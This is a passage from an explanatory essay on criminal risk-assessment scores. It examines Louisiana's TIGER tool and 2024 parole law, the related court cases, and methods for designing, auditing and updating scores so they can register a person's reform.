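Existing records aren't enough to determine whether people recognize reform, because agencies seldom follow up on cases in which an official thought someone had changed. To test this, officers and board members would need to record their own risk estimate, their reason, and their evidence each time they want to lower a score because a person has changed. Researchers could then check whether "sober for a year, with clean tests" predicts outcomes better than "good attitude". A reason that repeatedly predicts well could become an item on the tool.

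Probation is the easiest place to start because everyone is already in the community, where researchers can see what each person does. Officers would flag people they consider reformed, and a lottery would move half of them to lighter supervision, as in the trial for people whose scores had fallen. If flagged people who stay at their old level have fewer new arrests than unflagged people with the same score and supervision, the officers have noticed something the score doesn't reflect. If flagged people on lighter supervision do as well as those who stay at the old level, acting on the officers' judgment is also safe. The researchers should count new arrests rather than broken rules, since an officer who has vouched for someone may be slower to report him for breaking a rule.

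Detecting a difference between 40% and 30% would take about 350 people in each group, so the lottery alone would need about 700 flagged people. Federal officers lowered only about 250 scores in nearly five years, so even a system as large as the federal one would have to encourage officers to flag people more often.

Parole decisions are harder to study because no one can observe whether the people kept in prison would have reoffended. A tool might estimate that each of 200 prisoners has a 40% chance of reoffending. The parole board decides that 100 of them have reformed, releases them and keeps the rest. If 25 of those released reoffend, the board seems to have done better than the tool, which predicted 40. But the board recognized reform only if the prisoners it kept would have reoffended at a higher rate than those it released.

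| | 100 men released | 100 men refused | Rate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board can recognize reform | 25 reoffend | 55 would have reoffended | 40% |
| The board can't, and the tool's estimate is too high | 25 reoffend | 25 would have reoffended | 25% |

The board would see the same 25 new offenses in both cases. Following refused prisoners after their eventual release would help, but they will be older by then, and prison may have raised or lowered their risk. The Georgia method is cleaner. If chance decides which panel hears a case, and some panels lower scores more readily than others, researchers can compare everyone who went before a generous panel with everyone who went before a strict one, whether released or not. Generous panels release some people whom strict panels would have refused, and those people's later arrests would show how often the generous panels were right.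 For prisoners whom every panel refuses, researchers would still have to rely on what happens when their sentences end, or on an assumption about how they would have behaved.

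## May a score that its subject cannot lower decide the outcome?

Boards and officers can usually overrule a risk score, but since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board has been able to release a prisoner only if a risk tool has rated him low risk. Most of what the tool counts happened before he went to prison. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large numbers of prisoners from parole.

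### A tool for choosing programs

The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built the tool, called TIGER (Targeted Interventions Gaining Enhanced Reentry), with a $1.75 million federal grant. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes it as a tool for assessing risk, needs and responsivity, within an initiative for people at medium to high risk of reoffending. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to flood the highest-risk prisoners with counseling, therapy and job training. The 2024 law denies those prisoners parole.

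TIGER's inputs include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. According to ProPublica, the score does not take into account anything he does in prison to reform himself.

But LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting the university's work, reports that the state had used TIGER since 2018 to help decide whom to parole, not just to choose programs. TIGER replaced a 13-question tool with an accuracy of 62%, and the article gives TIGER's accuracy as at least 80%, based on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 releases. The article doesn't define accuracy. If it means the share of correct forecasts, the old tool was barely better than predicting that nobody would return to prison, which would have been right 58% of the time, since about 42% of people returned within five years.

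The old tool also put most prisoners in the middle of its scale, and Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that almost nobody got out as a result. TIGER rated most people low risk. In 2016, Nordyke used a low rating to help win parole for Andrew Hundley, who had spent 19 years in prison for a murder he committed at 15. Law students at the university later used scores to argue for other prisoners' release. The designers were therefore happy for TIGER to be used as evidence at parole hearings, but the new law made a bad score a reason to deny a prisoner a hearing.

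### Two votes, three votes, no hearing

The old rule is visible in the text of the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024). A panel of three could grant parole on two votes if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. Otherwise he needed all three votes. The 2024 law requires a unanimous vote for everyone and makes the conditions compulsory. A prisoner must have:

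- gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offense (it used to be 12);
- completed 100 hours of pre-release classes, if his prison offers them;
- finished drug treatment, if he needs it;
- finished a literacy, education or job skills program, or earned a high school equivalency certificate;
- received a low-risk rating.

A prisoner can work toward every condition for parole except the risk score. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings when ProPublica reported on the law, though some were not eligible for parole anyway. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the parole board canceled at least 70 hearings because of scores.

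One of those hearings was Calvin Alexander's. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. His moderate rating was partly due to an old parole violation, for drinking and staying out past his curfew after a 1994 drug conviction.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history. He was serving 40 years for drug offenses and for carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. At his hearing in 2021, his warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after he could no longer earn time off his sentence for them. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said he thought it was. The panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver, and had not violated his parole.

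Allen's success doesn't prove that the tool was wrong about him. If 40 of every 100 people with his rating reoffend, most will do as well as he has. A panel might have refused Alexander too, but no panel can now consider that he is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair.

Alexander can still ask for a commutation, which shortens a sentence. Getting one takes four votes from the pardon board and then the governor's approval. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) predicts more applications for commutation as people lose the chance of parole.

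### Why releases fell

Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 after campaigning against early release. ProPublica compared his first two years with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole at the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so both the smaller number of hearings and the stricter panels matter.

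The score rule can't explain the whole fall in paroles. It took effect in August 2024, but the board granted only 71 paroles in all of 2024, about six a month, compared with 32 a month in 2023. ProPublica also reports six a month for the period just after the rule began, so the rate must already have been about that low before it. Paroles rose to 114 in 2025, the rule's first full year. Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members, and the two strictest voted for parole in only about 21% of cases.

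The board held 343 hearings in 2024, and adding the 70 that were canceled still gives less than half the earlier yearly average. The rule may have mattered much more by 2025, because people who knew they were barred would never have had a hearing scheduled.

Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, gave other reasons for the fall. Laws passed in 2017 made more people eligible for parole, and after they left, the remaining prisoners were more likely to have committed violent or sexual offenses. The board reports that the share of prisoners convicted of violent offenses rose from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025. This probably explains some of the decline that began in 2020. But a change that took 13 years does not explain well why releases dropped from 32 a month to six in about a year.

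### Efficiency and public safety

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told colleagues that hopeless applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. If there was a backlog, the board could have used scores to hear the most promising cases first. Instead, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the same law requires the board to schedule hearings in the order people apply, as far as it can.

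Landry's main argument was public safety. He said programs in prison were returning unreformed and violent people to the streets, and that these people then came back into the system "again and again". The corrections department's figures don't fit that description of parole. Within five years, 22.2% of people released on parole had returned, compared with 40.3% of those who left at the end of their sentences. Sheryl Ranatza, who chaired the board, cited a similar gap as evidence that careful review and supervision work.

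The gap could exist even if parole had no effect on anyone. Suppose 500 prisoners each have a 20% chance of returning to prison and another 500 each have a 45% chance. The board paroles 300 people, all from the safer group, and 20% of them return. Of the 700 who stay until the end of their sentences, 265 return, or 38%. The board would deserve some credit for its choices, but parole wouldn't have made anyone less likely to return. The records of people like Allen, whom the board released despite a moderate or high rating, would be a better test of whether the board could see things that TIGER missed.

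Many of the people whom the rule bars from parole will still get out early, because Louisiana law gives time off for good behavior. The rule therefore often delays release instead of preventing it, and these prisoners go home without a panel having asked whether they are ready. Since fiscal year 2025, the board has reviewed their risks and needs before they leave to decide whether special conditions of supervision would help them, which is close to what TIGER was for.

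The low-risk requirement was still in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* in July 2026. House Bill 491, which would have let some people serving life sentences seek parole, included the same condition and was still in committee in June. Lawmakers do reward effort in other ways, including through a law that shortens sentences for people who earn an associate's degree (Bell, 2026, *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off*).

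### Changing the rules after the crime

The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including those that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and prisoners can't lower their scores.

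The Supreme Court has allowed some retroactive changes to parole. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995), California had let its parole board wait up to three years, instead of one, before giving another hearing to people convicted of more than one killing. The Court upheld the change, partly because the board first had to find that release in the meantime was unlikely and because the standards for release stayed the same. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), Georgia had lengthened the wait between hearings from three years to eight for people serving life sentences. The Court held that a prisoner must show a significant risk of longer imprisonment, either from the rule itself or from how the board applies it.

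Louisiana's rule lacks the features that led the Court to uphold California's. It changes who can be released, and it takes away a prisoner's chance of release without requiring anyone to find that the chance was poor. Allen's case shows that people with moderate ratings had some chance. In *Warden v. Marrero* (1974), the Court remarked that taking parole eligibility from people already in prison would raise a serious constitutional question.

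The state could answer that parole was always at the board's discretion. A prisoner with a moderate rating already needed a unanimous vote, and some members refused everyone above low risk, so he may have lost only a slim chance of release. Under *Garner*, whether this argument succeeds could depend on how many prisoners with moderate ratings the board used to release.

In *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden*, decided in March 2026, the Louisiana Supreme Court considered a different claim about retroactive parole rules. A New Orleans judge had ordered the release of a man convicted of murder in 1975, but the court overturned the order because prisoners must bring parole disputes in Baton Rouge. A challenge to the score rule would probably have to start there too.

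### People sentenced as children

Adults have no general constitutional right to parole, but people sentenced for crimes they committed as children have a stronger claim. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the Supreme Court barred life without parole for people under 18 who had not killed anyone. States do not have to release them, but must give them "some meaningful opportunity to obtain release based on demonstrated maturity and rehabilitation". The Court later banned mandatory life without parole for children who kill. In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), it applied that ban to people already in prison and allowed states to comply by considering them for parole.

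Louisiana complied by offering parole, but it requires a low-risk rating for these prisoners too. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 425 (HB 280)* (2026) shows that lawmakers tidied up this part of the code in 2026 and kept the requirement. Under a 2020 law, panels must also consider a young offender's "unique ability to mature and grow", but a prisoner with a moderate rating never reaches a panel.

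TIGER also counts age at first arrest, and an early first arrest usually raises a risk score. If it does so here, a person's youth at the time, which the Supreme Court treats as a reason for leniency, can help keep that person from getting a hearing. The tool doesn't exclude everyone in this position, since Hundley was rated low risk. For those it does exclude, *Graham* seems to offer a better argument than the ban on retroactive punishment, because it directly concerns whether a prisoner can show that he has changed.

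Challenging a tool in court can be hard. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Flores v. Stanford*, a New York case in which the company behind COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality on the expert who examined the tool.

### One factor among several

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long. It also required warnings about the tool's limits, including doubts about its treatment of minorities. The court thought a sentence based on the score alone would raise questions about the defendant's right to an individual decision.

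*Loomis* doesn't bind Louisiana, and it concerned sentencing, where defendants have more rights than prisoners seeking parole. Still, three former Louisiana board members made the same distinction when they told ProPublica that TIGER was acceptable as one factor among many. The distinction is hard to enforce because a judge can rely heavily on a score and then list other reasons. Louisiana's rule is unusual because it makes clear how much the score mattered.

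In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life, challenged five assessment tools used by the prison service, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the original Static-99. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its legal duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known for years that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people and had not done the research to find out. The court neither found the tools biased nor forbade their use.

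Louisiana's law requires a "validated" instrument, but validating an instrument for one purpose doesn't validate it for another. TIGER's designers tested how well it predicted who would return to prison. Such a test could support using TIGER to rank people, but it doesn't show that a hearing would reveal nothing useful about people with moderate ratings. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prisoners, so the question in *Ewert* of whether a tool works equally well for different groups matters there too.

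Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems from estimating a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime from verifiable facts, and it might not cover a tool built mostly on convictions. Other AI tools that police and similar authorities use to predict reoffending count as high-risk and are subject to requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

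Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," National Law Review, July 2026). Rules for AI built into regulated products will follow on August 2, 2028. A points table that a clerk could add up by hand may not count as AI.

An EU directive from 2016 fits Louisiana's situation better. It covers the data that police, courts and prisons use. It forbids basing a decision that seriously affects a person solely on automated processing, unless a law allows this and gives the person a right to human intervention. Louisiana's 2024 law leaves the board no power to intervene.

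### When a record is too old to report

American law treats some facts about a person as too old to report. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, companies that sell background reports generally can't include an arrest more than seven years old unless it led to a conviction. The limit doesn't apply to reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more. Federal law has set no time limit on reporting convictions since 1998, although some states, including California, stop these companies from reporting most convictions after seven years.

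The federal rule doesn't fit well with the research on clean years. A 30-year-old shoplifting conviction can still appear in a report, although someone who has stayed out of trouble since then is probably about as safe as other people of the same age. The rule also governs companies, not prisons, so it didn't stop Louisiana from counting a parole violation from the 1990s against Alexander.

A time limit on records would be harder to design for prison scores, because a record's age is weaker evidence of reform if the person has spent the years since in prison. Still, it would be strange to protect a job applicant from a stale arrest but not a prisoner from a stale parole revocation when his release depends on it.

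### Bars that people accept

The former board members' view suggests a principle that a score a person can't lower may inform a decision about him but must not settle it. The most serious objection is that the law already sets many limits based on facts people can't change. A man convicted of murder can't undo it, and many states deny parole to murderers. American airline pilots must retire at 65 however healthy they are. Anyone who accepts these limits needs a reason to reject a score just because it is fixed.

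Limits based on the offense are different because they are part of the punishment. The legislature decides what a crime deserves, the person can know the penalty in advance, and the prosecution has to prove the crime. Such a limit doesn't depend on a prediction, and the offense may be a poor predictor of reoffending. Nordyke said that not one person convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison in the 15 years of releases used to develop TIGER.

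A score can turn facts that nobody would punish into a reason to keep someone in prison. Legislators would struggle to defend a law that denied parole to people who had never held a steady job, but a score that counts work history can have the same effect without anyone having to defend it.

The pilots are a harder case, because their age limit is based on a prediction about a group and they can't escape it. But the limit takes away a job, not freedom, and it applies to every pilot who reaches 65. People outgrow minimum ages, such as the voting age, but a moderate rating based on a person's past may last as long as the sentence.

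So a bar isn't always unfair just because the person can't lower the score. If Louisiana had announced before the crime that anyone with two parole revocations would serve a full sentence, the rule would be harsh but would resemble an ordinary law on repeat offenders. The principle is much more convincing when the state uses a prediction to keep someone in prison and adopts the rule after the crime.

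Supporters of the bar could also argue that canceling hearings might lose little accuracy, since parole interviewers in Pennsylvania could not predict who would fail. But Louisiana does not trust its tool enough to release a prisoner on a low rating alone. He still needs a hearing, where a single member can refuse him parole.

Tyrone Charles was 20 when police arrested him for armed robbery, and he received a 50-year sentence. By July 2025 he was 53 and presumably had a low rating, since he got a hearing. He apologized to his victim, and the head of a reentry nonprofit promised him housing and work. Two of the three panel members voted to release him. The third, Steve Prator, had been Shreveport's police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery, and his vote kept Charles in prison.

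If TIGER is reliable enough to hold Alexander without a hearing, it should count heavily in Charles's favor. Louisiana's board can be stricter than the score but never more lenient, although research on overrides suggests that staff reduce accuracy more when they raise risk levels than when they lower them.

Lawmakers also left officials to choose the tool and define "low risk". The statute doesn't name TIGER and requires only a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved. The department could therefore change thousands of people's eligibility by moving a cutoff. It could also approve a tool that takes account of what prisoners do, without waiting for a new law.

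Restoring the old voting rule would require legislation, but it would let the score make parole harder to get without ruling it out. Under that rule, a prisoner with a low rating needed two votes, and one with a moderate rating needed three. The board would spend more time on hearings. But a year in a Louisiana prison costs about $37,000, compared with about $2,200 for supervising someone on parole, so the board wouldn't have to parole many people like Allen to cover the cost of the extra hearings.

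## How to build and supervise a score that can register reform

A better tool than TIGER would probably keep a person's fixed record, because it predicts reoffending, but also adjust the estimate for his current situation and the time since his last offense. Each addition has a drawback, and an agency also has to keep checking the tool after adopting it.

### A score that depends on the date

Researchers use hazard models to study reassessment, but a designer can also use one as the score itself:

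h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b·s + c·d(t))

Here h(t) is the hazard t years after release, and h0(t) is the baseline hazard for a person with no points. The term s is the person's points from their fixed record, and d(t) is their points for problems they have at time t. The weights b and c are estimated from data. If c is 0.25, each problem point multiplies the hazard by e^0.25, or about 1.28, and solving the problem removes that increase.

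The formula fits the reset principle because it can estimate risk starting from any later day. For a man who has been out for four years, the chance of a new offense in the next year is 1 − exp(−h), if his yearly hazard h stays level that year.

The baseline falls as clean time builds up, which lowers everyone's hazard in the same proportion. If a long record makes one man four times as risky as another at release, the formula still rates him four times as risky after 15 clean years. But in the North Carolina results, people with the longest records ended up close to those who had started at the lowest risk. To match that pattern, the formula has to give the record less weight as clean time builds up.

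A simple rule is to halve the weight of each offense every H years, so that an offense worth one point at release is worth 0.5^(t/H) points t years later. If H is five, the offense counts for half a point after five years and a quarter of a point after ten. The score falls gradually under this rule, whereas a rule that ignores convictions after seven years lowers it all at once.

The designer can try several values of H and keep the one that best predicts reoffending among people whose data was not used to build the tool. He should fit H and the baseline together, or the same clean years may lower the score twice. If H is too short, a man who offends every four years will look nearly harmless just before his next offense. Clean years count only in the community, so the count should stop while a person is in prison. Apart from aging, a prisoner can then lower his score only through d(t).

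### One man over ten years

Marcus and all the numbers in this example are invented. He leaves prison with five convictions, worth one point each, and four problem points: two for heavy drinking, one for having no job and one for friends who still commit crimes. He commits no new offense in the next ten years. The baseline stays at 0.04 a year, so that time affects only the weight of the record. The weight b is 0.3, c is 0.25 and H is five years.

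Staff calculate the record-only score once, at release. In place of his actual problems, it uses two problem points, the average for people with his record. The reassessed score counts his five convictions at full weight and updates his problem points. The time-weighted score gives the convictions less weight as they age but still uses the average problem points. The score in the last column updates his problem points and also gives older convictions less weight. Each percentage is the chance of a new offense in the following year.

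| Years out | Marcus's situation | Problem points | Record-only | Reassessed | Time-weighted | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drinking, no job, old friends | 4 | 26% | 39% | 26% | 39% |
| 2 | Sober, working, old friends | 1 | 26% | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | Laid off, drinking, old friends | 4 | 26% | 39% | 13% | 21% |
| 7 | Sober, working, old friends | 1 | 26% | 21% | 11% | 9% |
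| 10 | Sober, working, new friends | 0 | 26% | 16% | 9% | 6% |

For the reassessed score in year two, the exponent is 0.3 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, and e^1.75 is 5.75. Multiplying by 0.04 gives a hazard of 0.23, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−0.23), or 21%.

Suppose the probation service closely supervises anyone above 20%. Under the record-only score, Marcus reports every week for ten years. Under the reassessed score, he falls below the cutoff only after he has dealt with every problem on the list. Under the time-weighted score, close supervision ends after 18 months, and he doesn't get it during his relapse in year five, when he could probably use some help. With both changes, he gets close supervision at release and during the relapse, but not at the other times in the table.

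These numbers are invented, so they can't show that the last column is the most accurate. If drinking is only a marker for Marcus, the jump in year five is a false alarm. The last column also requires an officer to be in touch with him in year five to know that he is drinking, while the time-weighted score needs only a calendar and a check for new convictions.

The designer also has to decide how a new conviction affects the weight of old ones. If Marcus were convicted again in year seven, adding a full point while the old convictions kept fading would raise his time-weighted risk from 11% to 15%. Restoring the old convictions to full weight would raise it to 33%. The first rule keeps a minor conviction from erasing the credit for seven years without one. But a new conviction is also some evidence that the old pattern is back, so the old ones may deserve part of their weight again. A designer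 can test both rules against the data.

### An expiry date on every score

If nobody had rescored Marcus in year five, his file would still have shown 21%. An agency that treats an old score as current is carrying it forward, as a hazard model does when there is no new score. An expiry date limits how long the agency can do this.

A score's reassessment date should depend on what the score measures. Lee and colleagues recommend updating the fast-changing ACUTE-2007 at least every 30 days. For the slower STABLE-2007, they favor six months over twelve, but say agencies should weigh the gain against the cost. An officer supervising 50 men would spend 50 to 100 hours a year on monthly ACUTE ratings, at five to ten minutes each, and another 150 to 200 hours interviewing everyone for STABLE twice a year, not counting file review. Because updating STABLE hardly improved prediction, it seems reasonable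 to save time by interviewing people once a year, or sooner if they can point to a change.

An agency also needs a rule for expired scores, since late reassessments in England and Wales suggest that backlogs are likely. If a parole hearing can't go ahead without a current score, a backlog delays the prisoner's hearing. It would be fairer to hold the hearing anyway and bar the board from using the old score against him. The board would then know less about some dangerous people, but the agency would have a good reason to keep its assessments up to date.

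### Testing whether a score can be lowered

Before adopting a tool, an agency can test whether some people have no way to get a better result. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) developed such a test in *Prediction without Preclusion*, mainly with loans in mind. The auditor lists how each fact about a person can change, works out every combination of facts that person could reach, and scores them all. If no combination gets the person across the cutoff, the prediction is fixed.

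In one invented example, a lender knows whether applicants have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. The most accurate model refuses only people for whom both are true. Nobody can become younger or undo an earlier application, so the model permanently refuses all 42 people in this group, although 15 would have repaid.

The same test works on the five-item table at the start, where finding a job removes one point and giving up alcohol removes two.

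| | Points now | Totals he can reach | Can he reach 6, the top of the middle band? | Can he reach 3, the top of the lowest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes, by giving up alcohol | No |
| Second man, with a revoked parole | 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | No | No |

Marcus's reassessed score has the same kind of trap. A man with six convictions and no current problems would still score 21%, so he could never get below the 20% line. If his convictions lost half their weight every five years, he could get below it about four months after release.

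The list of possible changes has to account for how facts are connected. A person can gain a diploma but not lose one, and five more clean years also make him five years older. For prisoners, the list also needs a deadline, because a score that a man can lower only at 41 doesn't help him at a hearing when he is 35. Kothari and colleagues warn that a test based only on rules that apply to everyone can prove that a model leaves some people no way to lower their score, but can't prove that everyone has one. Such a test might count a course that a man's prison doesn't offer, so an agency should repeat the test using only the courses that are really open to him.

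Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, extended the test from individuals to whole groups. They applied it to Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, which rates a person low risk only if they score below five points. They held age and sex fixed and let everything in the criminal history change, and still found two groups, defined by age and sex, whose members can never get a low rating. Being male adds one point, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so most of the remaining points needed to reach five presumably come from youth.

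The audit needed the published formula but no data on defendants. Checking only the people in a data set can miss fixed predictions. In one set of loan records, it missed them in 37% of the groups that Lawless and colleagues examined.

Under the Pennsylvania tool, men under 21 can't get the low-risk flag that prompts a judge to order a background report, whatever their record. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) overstates this result by describing the tool as predicting that all of them will reoffend. As Pruss explains, the tool also has a middle category, so a man who isn't rated low-risk is not necessarily predicted to reoffend.

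Cheon and colleagues' method only requires an auditor to enter facts and see the resulting prediction, so it could work on a tool with a secret formula. The auditor tests random feasible changes to a person's facts. If 299 in a row leave the prediction the same, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of feasible changes would alter it.

They tried this on models they had built from the records of 29,400 people in New York State, which used 14 facts to predict rearrest within three years of release. They let people's past arrests drop to zero, which is impossible in reality, and their participation in programs increase. They report that 17.3% of the people predicted to reoffend would still have had the same prediction. But they also count 5,084 people with fixed predictions, which is 17.3% of all 29,400, so the share among those predicted to reoffend was probably higher. A test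 that left past arrests unchanged would have found at least as many fixed predictions.

The method can also show which facts keep a person's score from changing, by letting one fixed fact vary at a time. The two that mattered most were age at release and a label for drug abuse, which Cheon and colleagues had treated as permanent. Such a label could expire after a period of sobriety, giving the person a way to change their score.

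A fixed prediction may be correct, because the person may really be high risk. Removing the facts that cause it could make the score less accurate, and adding facts that people can change makes the score easier to fake. Cheon and colleagues measured how easily people could manipulate models that detect automated social media accounts. The most accurate model had an AUC of 0.763, but account owners could have manipulated about 60% of its predictions. A model that used only facts they couldn't change had an AUC of 0.570. The researchers tested 901 models, and the best of the 76 that were hard to manipulate reached 0.727. A similar search for a prison tool would have less to gain, because criminal records predict better than the unchangeable facts about an account. But the result suggests that agencies can choose changeable items that are hard to fake instead of dropping them all.

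### When equally accurate models disagree

When a person is close to a cutoff, his rating may depend on which of several good models the agency happened to choose. In Catalonia, all 78 points-based models that Singh and Castillo built gave the same prediction for about 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, at least one model gave a different prediction, and most of these people were close to the cutoff.

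Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score any of the models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. They also describe it as a built-in appeal, because prisoners rarely have the means to show that another valid model would have rated them lower. These are the results for 1,000 people, 290 of whom reoffend, at the error rates they found among people released in 2019.

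| | One points model | Lowest of the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend but didn't | 305 | 197 |
| Reoffended despite a favorable prediction | 49 | 90 |

The rule spares 108 people a wrong prediction of reoffending but misses 41 more people who go on to reoffend. Whether that is better overall depends on how the prediction is used. Denying parole to 108 people who would not have reoffended is a serious harm, but missing 41 more reoffenders also means more victims. The tool now in use misses about 84% of reoffenders, compared with 31% for the lowest-score rule, because it predicts reoffending for very few people.

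Taking the lowest of 78 scores may work partly because it lowers predictions that were too high to begin with. Researchers need five years to be sure that someone has not reoffended, so the recent releases in the training data included only people who had. About 55% of the people in that data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, so models trained on it will tend to predict too much reoffending. A better comparison would be with a single model whose cutoff had been raised until it missed the same number of reoffenders. If that model did as well, the agency could avoid maintaining 78 models, though it could no longer argue that each person gets the benefit of the doubt.

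Replacing a model between two assessments can also hide a person's progress. If a man has finished a degree but the new model gives education less weight, his risk score may not fall. An agency should score him on both the old and the new model, so that he can see how his progress and the change of model each affected his score.

### Correcting the facts and recording overrides

A person who wants to challenge a score needs to know which facts went into it and how much each one counted. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his COMPAS score, didn't know how much each fact counted. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court never addressed this, although the company treats the weights as a trade secret.

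With a points table, an agency can print what a person's score would be if any one fact were wrong. Suppose two men in the invented example each dispute a parole revocation worth two points. Without it, the first man drops from ten points to eight and his estimated risk stays at 65%, while the second drops from seven to five and his falls from 65% to 40%. Staff with limited time should check the second man's file first.

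Some facts are accurate when entered but become false later. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a Michigan nonprofit, described one such case in the Daily Press article *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026). A young man had passed his earliest release date, but the state had classified him as a gang member and denied him parole. A review found that he had not been involved with the gang for years. The state removed the label, and he joined a program and was released. An expiry date on the label would have forced that review without a nonprofit having to take up his case.

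If staff record a reason for each override, that reason must accompany the score. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors in Catalonia opposed parole on the basis of a high RisCanvi score that staff had already lowered, with justification. Sending the court only the lowered score would prevent this, but it would also hide a bad override. Sending both scores with the reason seems better, so that nobody can quote the first one alone.

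### Checking the tool again

When an agency revalidates a tool, the results can depend on the length of the follow-up. A six-month follow-up would have missed the racial gap that Han and colleagues found among defendants with low COMPAS scores.

Checking at every point in time makes it more likely that some gap will appear by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the race labels at random within each risk category many times and recorded the largest gap each time. They counted the real gap only if it was bigger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. An agency could use the same test to check whether people whose scores fell to a given level do as well as people whose scores were always at that level.

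A tool can also become inaccurate because society changes. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They built models to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 using data on people born between 1979 and 1988, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The models were accurate for the older group but overpredicted arrests in the younger one by 56% to 89%, depending on the information they used. At the upper end, the predicted arrest rate was 34% and the actual rate was about 18%.

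The ranking suffered too, because on average only 53% of the people these models put in the top quarter for risk were also in the top quarter under models built on the younger group. The overprediction appeared among Black, Latino and White participants, and it shrank but did not disappear when the models included earlier arrests.

Lowering every prediction by the same amount wouldn't have fixed this, because the weights had changed as well. Having a single parent, for example, predicted arrest much more strongly in the younger group. Leaving out drug arrests, in case drug policing had changed, made almost no difference.

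The people studied were ordinary Chicagoans, most of whom had no record when the predictions began, so the error for people leaving prison could be smaller or larger. Arrests fell steeply in Chicago over this period, and where crime is rising, an old tool would underpredict instead. Still, a tool built on data from a more violent generation can make a man look unreformed when he is doing as well as others of his own generation.

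Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updating and note that New York City used a bail tool from 2003 to 2020 without changing it. They also suggest giving old data less weight, which a designer could do with the same halving rule used for old offenses. This leaves less information about rare outcomes such as serious violence. Even an updated tool can't be fully current, because one that predicts three years ahead has to learn from people released at least three years ago. In the meantime, an agency can compare predicted and actual arrests in the first few months after release and watch for a growing gap.

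### Michigan's 30%

Michigan is testing a prisoner classification tool that it expects to update continuously. According to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the tool uses real-time data to assign prisoners to one of four security levels, while the old system collects its information on a schedule. The levels determine how freely the state's prisoners, about 32,000 people, can move and which activities they can join. People at lower levels may get more access to job training and college courses. The pilot began on December 1, 2026, in selected men's prisons, and a nonprofit called Recidiviz is helping to develop the tool.

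The state expects the new system to predict future violence about 30% better, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the announcement does not explain how the state calculated this. The Daily Press article instead describes the 30% figure as a target for reducing the risk of violence.

Prison assaults are rare enough that the difference matters a lot. CBS News reports 355 assaults on Michigan prison staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, 882 in total. If a different person committed each one, the attackers would make up 2.8% of prisoners, though some assaults surely go unreported. Suppose the old system puts 6,400 people in its high-risk group, and 350 of the 882 attackers are among them. Here are some things "30% better" could mean, with invented starting figures in the first three rows.

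| Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The high-risk group stays the same size but includes 30% more of the attackers | 350 | 455 |
| The AUC's lead over guessing grows by 30% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The AUC itself rises by 30% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Assaults fall by 30% | 882 | 617 |

Under the first meaning, 5,945 of the 6,400 people in the high-risk group, or 93%, would still not attack anyone that year. The claim can't refer to the share of correct forecasts unless the old system was right less than 77% of the time, because a 30% increase from 77% would exceed 100%.

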